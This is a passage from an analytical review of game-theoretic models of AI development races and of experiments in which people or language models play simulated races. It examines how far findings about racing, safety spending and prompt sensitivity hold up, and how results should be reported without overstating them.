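| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% | 74% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 65% | 44% | 87% |

With κ fixed, labs race as fast as they can with 5 percent of their computing power reserved for safety. Making each lab count all the hazard it adds would lower its hurdle to 2.75 percent a month, but V never gets that high at this level of danger. Removing the hazard externality alone would change nothing, so the contest accounts for the whole gap when it is removed second. Less danger makes the contest less important if the modeller assumes that labs would still race at the same speed, but more important on average if the assumption is that the market still rewards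 a head start as much.

The second assumption seems more natural for a forecast, because customers in a safer world would have no obvious reason to care less about who arrives first. Refitting makes sense for someone who has observed how fast the labs are moving and wants to explain it. Gan's 50 percent is an assumption about a future period, so no such observation supports it.

### Where the refitting breaks down

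If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose 50 percent research. At a probability of 10 percent, V at that share is 0.63 percent a month, which is below the 0.75 percent hurdle labs would have without a contest. So they would spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed won them no prize. If the contest is removed first, the share of the gap it explains drops from 69 percent to 58, then 35 and finally zero as the probability falls towards the 11.8 percent limit.

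This limit is close to many people's estimates. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. These are not directly comparable with his figure, which should be higher because it assumes development at full speed. Still, someone who put the full-speed probability at 10 percent could not use this model to conclude that the contest is what makes labs race at the assumed speed.

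The refitting also fails if takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month of exposure adds more danger and labs have more reason to hurry through. With a nine-month takeoff, V stops rising at 16 percent research and falls beyond that. A κ chosen to put the hurdle at 50 percent would make that share worse than any nearby share, and a lab could do better by almost stopping or by racing to the limit. The AI Futures Model's published median forecasts for this stretch of progress range from 9 to 18 months, so the 13-month limit falls within the plausible range.

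Neither limit means that the race disappears. Gan also tested different takeoff lengths with κ held at 0.075. Labs spend 95 percent of their computing power on research if takeoff at full speed lasts 9 or 12 months, and 33 percent if it lasts 36. The length of takeoff therefore affects the labs' speed but has little effect on the contest's average share of the gap, which stays at 65 or 66 percent.

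### Directions and sizes

Racing labs move faster than labs under a common rule in every case Gan reports, but the size of the gap varies. At 75 percent danger, the rule lengthens takeoff from 18 to 69 months, and at 25 percent it would lengthen it to about 48. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months, the rule lengthens it to 84. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent, so most of the safety in the headline comparison comes from a delay of more than four years.

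The finding that delay is worthwhile depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If it does not grow, slowing down only adds months of exposure. V is below zero however much the labs spend on research, so nobody has a reason to delay, with or without a common rule. If safety research is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, racing labs use 95 percent of their computing power for capability research and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89 percent. More productive safety research lowers the risk, but labs respond by racing faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. None of the reported tests varies this assumption, although a similar one decided which policy was better in his two-country model.

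In Gan's calculations, the total danger rises as the number of labs grows from one to five, under both assumptions about how much hazard each lab carries. The claim that competition makes each lab race harder holds in general only under the assumption used in the main version, where each lab carries a smaller part of the total hazard as labs are added. Two labs then spend 11 percent of their computing power on research, three spend 50 percent, and four or five spend 95 percent. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of hazard, five labs have the same hurdle as two and so choose the same research share. The total hazard is still 2.5 times as large, because there are 2.5 times as many labs.

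One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve. If the lab makes a smaller cut, its rivals may slow down or speed up. With three labs, rivals slow down slightly if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly three, so any change to it determines which way rivals respond.

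Some of Gan's policy conclusions follow from the structure of the model, so no choice of parameter values could reverse them. He concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race because it sets no limits on speed. In the model, labs choose their research share freely unless a rule restricts it, and the accord is represented only as higher safety spending. Raising that spending from 5 to 25 percent lowers the racing risk from 75 to 54 percent, while the labs increase their research share to 75 percent. If audits delayed releases in practice, the accord could slow the race in a way the model does not include.

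### Four strategic worlds

Some modellers report which outcome occurs in each region of the input space instead of giving a single answer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) do this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent, while a pausing state that wins is safe. The other inputs are the leader's advantage in capability, the winner's advantage W, the technological uncertainty σ, and the severity of a catastrophe C. When C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

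There are four possible worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each state would pause if it expected the other to do the same, but would race otherwise. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The boundaries come from comparing a state's expected payoff from pausing with its payoff from racing. If the two states are equally capable, a mutual pause is stable when

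C > W(1 − e^(−B))/(2q) − 1,

and pausing is the best choice even against a racing rival when

C > (1 − q)W(e^B − 1)/(2q) − 1.

Here q is the risk from racing and B = q/σ is the boost in speed that a state gets from racing. Below the first threshold the world is Preemption, between the two it is Trust, and above the second it is Safe Harmony. The published maps vary W and σ, as in the first three rows below. The formulas also show what happens if the racing risk changes:

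| Inputs | Trust begins at C = | Safe Harmony begins at C = |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, racing risk 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| σ raised to 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W lowered to 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Racing risk lowered to 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| Racing risk raised to 30% | 0.58 | 21.3 |

More uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner both make pausing easier, as Roussel and colleagues conclude. Raising the racing risk has a mixed effect because the same input sets both the danger and the speed a state gains by accepting that danger. When racing is riskier, a mutual pause is stable even if a catastrophe would do less harm, but a state needs a much stronger reason to pause alone because a reckless rival would be faster. The model would need a second input to separate danger from speed.

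Subversion occurs only when the states differ in capability. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, with the inputs in the table's first row. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 38 percent chance if only the leader pauses. Subversion then occurs when C is between 1.35 and 3.56. Both states race at lower values and pause at higher ones.

A map like this is more informative than a single verdict on whether a moratorium is in a state's interest, but it doesn't show where the real world falls. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutions as evidence that states see the cost of catastrophe as rising. That evidence supports an increase in C, but provides no value to compare with 1.59 or 8.86.

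### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

In that model, a high enough cost of catastrophe always leads both states to pause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players compete to deploy an AI worth V, at a cost of I. It works with probability p, and otherwise both players suffer a loss D. If the follower gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are:

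leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: SpV − (1 − p)D.

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The D term is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving the condition V > I/((1 − 2S)p). For example, if I is 1, p is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, players deploy once V exceeds 1.25, whatever D is. But when D is 10, the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds 3.75, and when D is 100, only if V exceeds 26.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds for a given D the suicide region, because players deploy there despite expecting a loss.

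The models disagree because they make different structural assumptions about what happens when one side holds back. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses lowers the risk because it might still win, and would then win safely. In Tan's comparison, if a player holds back, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of failure, so holding back makes nobody safer. Tan argues that this comparison describes a race already under way, while models in which the players can still agree to cooperate describe an earlier stage.

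The cancellation also requires both players' AIs to be equally safe. If a player believes that its own AI would work with probability 0.8 but its rival's with only 0.7, and D is 10, its threshold for deploying falls from 1.25 to zero. If it instead puts the rival's probability at 0.9, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2.5. When the probabilities differ, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and whether a larger one speeds up or slows down the race depends on whose AI the players think is safer.

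In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously while a safety threshold advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race forever. When it is high, racing cannot last, and in between, both racing and pacing are possible. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities for a while, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was the safest condition. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, so seeing what a rival is doing makes restraint easier to enforce, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level only once and cannot use the information this way.

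### Hiding nuclear weapons from better detectors

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a race between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that detect such programmes. An index of concealment starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards 120, while an index of detection starts at 50 and rises in steps. The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap between the indices.

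They combine three growth rates for concealment with two plans for detection. The usual plan raises detection by 9 points in ten years, while a large early programme raises it by 32. They also compare a constant rate of attempts to build weapons with a rate that rises up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years:

| Doubling time of concealment technology | Constant rate, usual plan | Constant rate, large programme | Rising rate, usual plan | Rising rate, large programme |
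|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well against slow or moderate growth in concealment but gives diminishing returns against the fastest. This holds for the percentage reduction in undetected attempts. If the rate of attempts is constant, the large programme prevents almost no undetected attempts in the fastest case. But if states respond to the gap, it prevents 0.54 there, more than in either of the slower cases. A government that wanted to prevent as many as possible might therefore find the programme most valuable when concealment grows fastest, even though the percentage reduction is smallest in that case.

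The large programme's benefit depends on a threshold that nobody has measured. In the model, states become much more willing to try once concealment leads by about 40 points. In the fastest case, the lead ends near 61 points under the usual plan and near 38 under the large programme. With the threshold at 40 points, the programme cuts the rate of attempts late in the decade by roughly 36 percent. The cut would be about 10 percent if the threshold were 20 points, and about 50 percent if it were 60.

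Allison and Herzog varied six inputs one at a time, and faster growth in concealment always meant more risk within the ranges they tested, but this ranking is little help in choosing a policy. Their reading of the other results is less reliable. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. According to their own equation, this change would multiply the chance of escaping detection by 0.85/0.90, which lowers the risk by less than 6 percent. They also rank this minimum as one of the two most important inputs, although varying it across its range changes the risk by about a quarter, while two inputs they call secondary change the risk by about 40 percent.

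### Where the race models agree

The most consistent finding is that rivals race less when winning is worth less relative to losing. Racing falls with lower enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with a smaller prize in Gan's, and with a smaller winner's advantage in the moratorium model. In Tan's example with D at 10, giving the follower 40 percent of the value raises the threshold for deploying from 1.25 to 6.25 and eliminates the suicide region. The amount of sharing needed differs between the models because each measures the prize and the danger in its own units.

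The finding that more competitors bring more danger is nearly as common, but teams with private information are an exception. Findings about information are less consistent. Secrecy helps in some one-off races but hurts in a race where firms can respond to each other. A worse catastrophe deters racing only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely.

Some of the agreement could come from assumptions these models share. In all of them, going faster means less safety. None includes the possibility that better control of AI systems also makes them more useful and so helps a lab win. Each also assumes that a catastrophe hurts every competitor, whereas in the race modelled by Han and colleagues, an unsafe developer bears the loss alone.

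The models of labs and states also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker who knows the payoffs and chooses the best reply. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election may act against its country's long-term interest. A lab's board, staff and investors can similarly disagree. Varying the enmity, the prize or the cost of catastrophe cannot test this assumption, because the competitors calculate their best reply in every run.

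## What changes when language models or people play the race?

Letting people or language models play a race is one way to test the assumption that players choose the best reply, since neither reliably does. The rules can stay the same, but a person makes each move after reading instructions, or a language model makes it after reading a prompt that describes its situation and options.

Having language models play the race adds inputs that have no numerical scale. The modeller has to choose a language model, give it a persona (a description of the character it plays), decide how to present earlier moves, such as in a paragraph or a table, and put the options in some order. The modeller cannot sample these choices from a range, as they could the size of a lead. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) notes that nobody can define the population of all possible prompts, and that even a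 trivial change of wording may turn the experiment into a different one. The modeller therefore has to write several versions, run each and compare the results.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or rerunning the same one, changed the models' decisions. In another study it cites, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

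### One persona in three formats

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The persona was a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, and ran each version 30 times with matched seeds on models from four families.

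When the persona was a paragraph, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 percent of rounds. When it was a list, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 23.0 percent. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from 62 to 88 points, so chance cannot explain it. The other models reacted differently:

| Model | Change in cooperation, paragraph to list | Change in cooperation, paragraph to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
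| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The three versions don't match word for word. The list has a separate line telling the player to stay strategic and competitive, while the paragraph mentions this only in passing. But the table has the same line as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 97 percent of rounds when given the table, so the extra emphasis can't be the whole explanation.

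Ye and colleagues also kept the paragraph and changed the description of the game. Calling the options fair cooperation and exploitation raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points over a standard description. Since cooperation cannot exceed 100 percent, it was at most 80.7 percent under the standard description, although the same paragraph had produced 98.2 percent in the persona test. This is most likely because the two tests used different game instructions. The player was asked for a reasonable action in the persona test but told to maximise its total points in the standard description. If so, a wording difference that the researchers did not set out to test lowered cooperation by at least 17 points.

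Changing the format of the game's history mattered less. It moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no detectable effect on the other three models.

### When both players can react

The researchers also tested each model against four scripted opponents, which always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the model's last move. Against these opponents, switching GPT-5.2's persona from paragraph to list changed its cooperation rate by 0.271 on average, ignoring direction. Against another copy of GPT-5.2, the change was 0.752. The change was also larger against a copy than against scripted opponents for Claude (0.777 versus 0.315) and Gemini (0.357 versus 0.070), but smaller for DeepSeek (0.013 versus 0.101).

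Retaliation could explain the growth, because one early defection can reduce cooperation for the rest of a game when both players respond to each other. But the effect of changing GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a table fell from 0.589 against scripted opponents to 0.012 against a copy of itself. Two copies cooperate almost all the time with either format, so the difference seen against scripted opponents nearly disappears. Testing an agent against scripted rivals can therefore overstate or understate how much the wording will matter in a race.

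A study can also miss an effect because of the outcome it measures. In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. Rewriting GPT-5.2's personas from bullets to prose left the type of action, such as posting or replying, unchanged in 99.7 percent of decisions. But the agents directed more of their replies and reposts at others who disagreed with them, and the network became markedly less divided by opinion.

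### Changing the description or the set-up

Ye and colleagues organise such tests with TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which separates changes in how the prompt describes a set-up from changes to the set-up itself. The first group covers the format, the order and placement of instructions, the wording and labels, the presentation of past events, and the sequence of otherwise identical interactions. The second covers eight kinds of design choice, including the language model, the agents' goals, the rules of interaction and the number of agents.

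How a modeller interprets a changed result depends on whether the race changed or only its description. If lab B wins when the prompt lists the labs' capabilities in a table and loses when it gives them in a sentence, the result depends on the description, because the race is the same in both cases. If B wins only when it can see A's capability, that may be a real finding about how information affects races.

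Some changes are hard to classify. TRAILS classifies showing an agent only the last three turns as a change of description, but limiting its memory to recent rounds as a change of design. Both take information away from the agent, so both seem to be changes of design.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, argues that stronger claims need more testing. Someone who uses a simulation to generate hypotheses should at least check that the result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. Using it to recommend a policy requires testing far more of the choices in both groups.

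### People in an idealised AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play two companies in a race like the one modelled by Han and colleagues. Each round, Safe development advanced a company by 1 step, while Unsafe development advanced it by 1.5 and paid more. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. The player further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

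The stated risk should matter a great deal. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, whereas two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The average player chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that Unsafe play would be linked to people's attitude to risk, which a separate task measured by having them choose between gambles. The data supported neither prediction.

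The researchers added the 10 percent risk group months later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent risk group. The higher rate of Unsafe play may therefore partly reflect who took part. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk groups are not statistically significant.

The title's claim about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis. In the fullest regression, each step by which a player trails raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third if both players chose Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant without a control for the player's first move. In simpler regressions without interactions, players who trail choose Unsafe slightly less often. Even in the fullest regression, the estimated effect of trailing is negative after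 a player's own Unsafe move.

Fear of losing is only one possible explanation. Since only winners can suffer a setback, a player who expects to lose can collect the higher payments for Unsafe development at no risk. A version of the race in which losers also faced the setback would help separate the two explanations.

People were also more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and this result has more support. It appears in every regression in the main analysis that includes the rival's last move, with a coefficient of at least 0.6. In the regression planned before the experiment, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057. This regression may understate the response, because each pair's baseline also absorbs habits the two players develop together.

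As a robustness check, Fernández Domingos and Han removed the one pair in their analysis whose race ended early because a player timed out. The coefficients hardly changed, but this removed only three of the 2,888 decisions. Comparing the regressions is a much harder test. No test covers the effect of the wording, because every player read that they were competing for "technological supremacy" and chose between options labelled SAFE and UNSAFE.

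### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models. They also compared the results with a model of a population in which players imitate those who earn more. This table shows the percentage of Unsafe choices for the five language models with published figures at each risk level:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
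|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the second round | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Prediction of the imitation model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Higher risk made the Gemini models more careful but had little effect on the GPT models tested, so studies that each used only one of these families would reach different conclusions about risk. Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

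GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but its moves follow a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each population's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51 percent, although Sonnet chose Unsafe much less often than people did.

The models' play also varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Wu and colleagues call this tendency the "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulations of social behaviour and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did reported less variation than among people. Where variation is too low,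 they recommend that researchers claim only qualitative, group-level patterns.

Low variation is a serious problem if one reckless competitor can cause a disaster. If one company in ten would always cut corners, a race between five companies chosen at random would include at least one of them 41 percent of the time. A simulation with five copies of the typical company would never include one.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payments and the length of the prompt, and each setting had only ten races, so these results hardly test the earlier finding that more competitors bring more danger.

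Assigned personas had much larger effects. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. But among people, a measured preference for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015).

In the larger races, the most risk-seeking personas reversed the apparent effect of falling behind. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading. With these personas, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who often choose them are more likely to be in the lead.

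### Did the player understand the race?

A language model can return a valid move without following the game, so Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, questions about the race and scored 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of the race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current state from past moves | 37.0% |
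| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen seemed to understand the race when asked only about the rules, but its overall accuracy was 52.1 percent. Supplying the result of the necessary calculation raised this to 75.6 percent, so arithmetic explained only some of its errors.

This audit covered only Qwen, and none of the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with human players. It shows why a comprehension check is necessary, but not that Claude or Gemini would fail one. Fernández Domingos and Han required their human players to pass a comprehension test within five attempts, and 27 people failed. Researchers should give each language model a similar test before interpreting its moves as strategy.

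Pham and colleagues also changed how the race was presented without changing its rules. In 30 races, they gave players a card showing how each combination of moves would affect their payoff, progress and risk that round. These players chose Unsafe 60.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent in 30 matched races without the card. The 95 percent intervals overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Only 3.3 percent of first-round choices changed, and most of the difference built up in later rounds.

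In another test, the researchers told Qwen eight stories about the same race and replaced Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories led to different play from an abstract version, by up to 34 points, when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. To isolate the direct effect of the story, the researchers also asked for new decisions at saved moments in earlier races, without letting the answers affect later rounds. The largest difference was then 16.7 points, which suggests that feedback during the race can add to the effect of wording.

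Two flaws make these results hard to interpret. The meaning of the letters alternated from one repetition to the next, so the design does not fully separate the effect of the letters from differences between repetitions. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly 12.5 percent of the time. Its moves show that it reacted to the presentation, but they do not show that it changed its strategy for winning.

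### Choosing models and paraphrases

Changing the language model can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, having more than two powers made war more likely with all four models tested, by 5 to 30 percentage points depending on the model. *The Prompt War* (2025) asked models whether to intervene militarily in 128 scenarios, with 100 runs of each. The models' average answers differed widely, but domestic support and the chance of victory were major influences on all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.5.

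More runs cannot make up for too few wordings. Suppose the modeller tests m wordings with n runs each. Let V_w be the variance between wordings and V_r the variance between runs with the same wording. The variance of the overall average is then

V_w/m + V_r/(mn).

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98, 23 and 97 percent of rounds with the three persona formats. If these formats were a random sample, the average would have a standard error of about 25 percentage points, even after a million runs of each. This is only a rough guide because there is no defined population of prompts to sample from, so the modeller should report the result for each wording as well as the average.

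A practical design tests several models with each of several paraphrases. The modeller should write the paraphrases before seeing any results and ask someone else to confirm that they contain the same information. If the conclusion holds for every combination, the modeller can add more runs to estimate the size of the effect. If it fails for one paraphrase, more runs with the others won't make it hold across all of them.

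The modeller should also count replies that the program cannot read. Ye and colleagues' program retried once and then recorded a defection, so a format that produced more unreadable replies would make players appear less cooperative. Pham and colleagues instead mark the whole race as contaminated, because a substituted move affects every later round.

Saving every prompt and reply is also essential because fixing the seed may not be possible. *The Prompt War* (2025) reported that no models outside OpenAI's infrastructure were known to let users set one. Without a fixed seed, researchers can rerun the experiment but may not be able to reproduce a particular race.

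### One wargame is one run

Governments and companies also explore races through wargames and tabletop exercises, in which teams of people play the competitors. As in the simulated classrooms, the players affect one another, so a whole exercise counts as a single run, however many decisions it involves. Pham and colleagues treat each race, not each decision, as the independent unit. Simulations with language models have the same problem. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), which compares models playing in English and Turkish, notes that earlier runs used one 30-round game per language, so the rounds were correlated rather than independent.

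A wargame that ends in escalation shows that escalation can happen under its rules, but the organisers can't tell from a single exercise whether that ending is usual or rare.

Treating one exercise as the standard human answer causes a similar problem. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with teams of students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of first-round decisions and 16 to 33 percent of second-round decisions. Judging by the number of decisions, students seem to have played each exercise only once. If so, nobody knows how often a second team would have agreed with the first, and 54 percent might be close to the highest agreement any player could reach.

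Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. The second-round agreement is therefore little better than chance. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had only one round and so was not included in the second-round figures.

Repeating an exercise with new teams is expensive, but language models can replay it many times at little cost. The replays may show where small changes lead to different endings, and the organisers can then vary those points when people next play. How often each ending occurs in the replays still describes the behaviour of the models, not of human decision-makers.

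### People respond to framing too

People's choices also depend on how options are worded, so a language model that reacts to wording might be realistic. To allow for this, the audit card that Ye and colleagues use to report their tests labels a change context-relevant if studies of people or established theory give it a meaningful counterpart in the situation being modelled. A strong response to a context-relevant change, such as describing defection as exploitation, limits the conditions under which a conclusion holds. If the model responds strongly to a change that isn't context-relevant, such as putting a persona into bullet points, that counts against the conclusion.

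A realistic model would also respond in the same direction as people and by a similar amount. The moral description raised cooperation by 19.3 points in GPT-5.2 and 2.2 points in DeepSeek, and had no detectable effect on Claude or Gemini. These responses cannot all match the human one. To find out which comes closest, researchers would have to give people the same descriptions. Fernández Domingos and Han used only one set of instructions, so their findings about human players could also depend on its wording.

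Averaging also works better with people. If a few of 338 players react oddly to a bulleted list, they barely change the average, and different people's quirks may cancel out. Thirty runs of GPT-5.2 share any quirk the model has, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

The objection is stronger if the real competitors will themselves be language models, such as agents that bid or negotiate for companies. Their sensitivity to formatting is then part of the race, not a fault in the simulation. The modeller should test the models and prompts that those companies are likely to use, because a persona that makes one model defect may have almost no effect on another.

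## How can sensitivity be reported without overstating the findings?

Most people who read about a simulated race see only a sentence or two describing its runs, and that summary can be stronger than the runs support even if every test was sound.

### A share of runs is not a probability

Suppose lab A starts the two-lab race at 1.5 times B's level and the finish is at 100 times A's starting level. B then wins if the ratio of its growth rate to A's exceeds 1.088. A modeller who draws that ratio uniformly from 0.9 to 1.3 finds that B wins in 53 percent of draws, since (1.3 − 1.088)/0.4 = 0.53. A second modeller draws it from 0.8 to 1.2 and gets 28 percent. Both used the same equations and equally wide ranges, so the 25-point difference comes entirely from centring the range on 1.1 or on 1.0.

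Tadepalli avoids this mistake when presenting his simulation of an intelligence explosion. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49 percent of draws, but he writes that "this share is not the probability" of one. He chose the input distributions to span the published evidence. He adds that the data are too noisy, and contain too little information about current AI development, to support a precise probability even if the model is right.

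His conclusion is less careful. He calls the 49 percent a likelihood and describes it as striking that this is lower than the 56 percent for the efficiency condition or the 85 percent for the capability condition alone. But two conditions can never hold together more often than either one holds, so no choice of inputs could have reversed that comparison.

The share of runs that a competitor wins can estimate its chance of winning within the model. In Arthur's market, technology A wins 55 percent of runs after a head start of one adopter. Those runs differ only in their random seeds, so the 55 percent estimates A's chance of winning with those exact inputs. If the inputs vary too, the share also depends on the ranges the modeller chose for them.

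A share of draws represents someone's probability if the input distributions match that person's beliefs, including beliefs about which values tend to occur together. One check is whether they would bet at the odds the ranges imply. A uniform range from 0.9 to 1.3 implies 3-to-1 odds that B grows faster than A, while a uniform range from 0.8 to 1.2 implies even odds.

The person also has to allow for the model being wrong. Let q be the probability that its equations are good enough, s the share of draws that B wins, and u B's chance of winning if the equations are not good enough. B's overall chance is then

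qs + (1 − q)u.

If s is 53 percent and q is 70 percent, the result can be anywhere from 37 to 67 percent, depending on u.

Weather forecasters can correct the shares from their model runs by comparing past shares with what happened. If it rains in 30 percent of a model's runs, they can look up how often it rained on past days with the same share, and correct the forecast if it rained on 40 percent of them. Even with 50 such days, they would know the true frequency only to within about 13 percentage points. A race to build the first superhuman AI happens once, so nobody can correct a share from a race model in this way.

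### Sentences that claim too much

"B's victory is robust" leaves out what the modeller changed. A better sentence is "B wins at any lead up to 1.7 if it grows 12 percent faster than A and the finish is at 100 times A's starting level." A reader who thinks the lead is 2 can see that this result doesn't cover their case.

Stating the ranges doesn't help much if they are too narrow. Suppose the modeller varies the lead from 1.45 to 1.55 and the growth ratio from 1.10 to 1.14, then writes "B won all 10,000 draws." B could not have lost, because the highest threshold in those ranges is 1.095, which is below the lowest ratio tested. With wider ranges, from 1.2 to 2 for the lead and 1.00 to 1.20 for the ratio, B wins only half the draws. The modeller should write "B won every draw in the narrow ranges but half in the wide ones," give both sets of ranges, and explain which set the evidence supports.

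"B has a 53 percent chance of winning, plus or minus 1 point" presents Monte Carlo error as the total uncertainty. The margin is correct for 10,000 draws but does not include uncertainty about which range of growth ratios to use. A corrected version is "B won 53 percent of 10,000 draws, with a Monte Carlo margin of 1 point, and 28 percent when the range of growth ratios was 0.1 lower."

Sensitivity indices rank inputs by how much they contribute to uncertainty about the outcome, which is easy to mistake for a ranking of causes. Tadepalli concludes that whether an explosion happens "depends mostly on how fast AI is getting cheaper to run", because efficiency progress has the highest sensitivity index. The index supports a narrower claim, which his paper also makes, that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. If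 everyone already knew that rate, its index would be zero, yet an explosion would still require fast enough efficiency progress.

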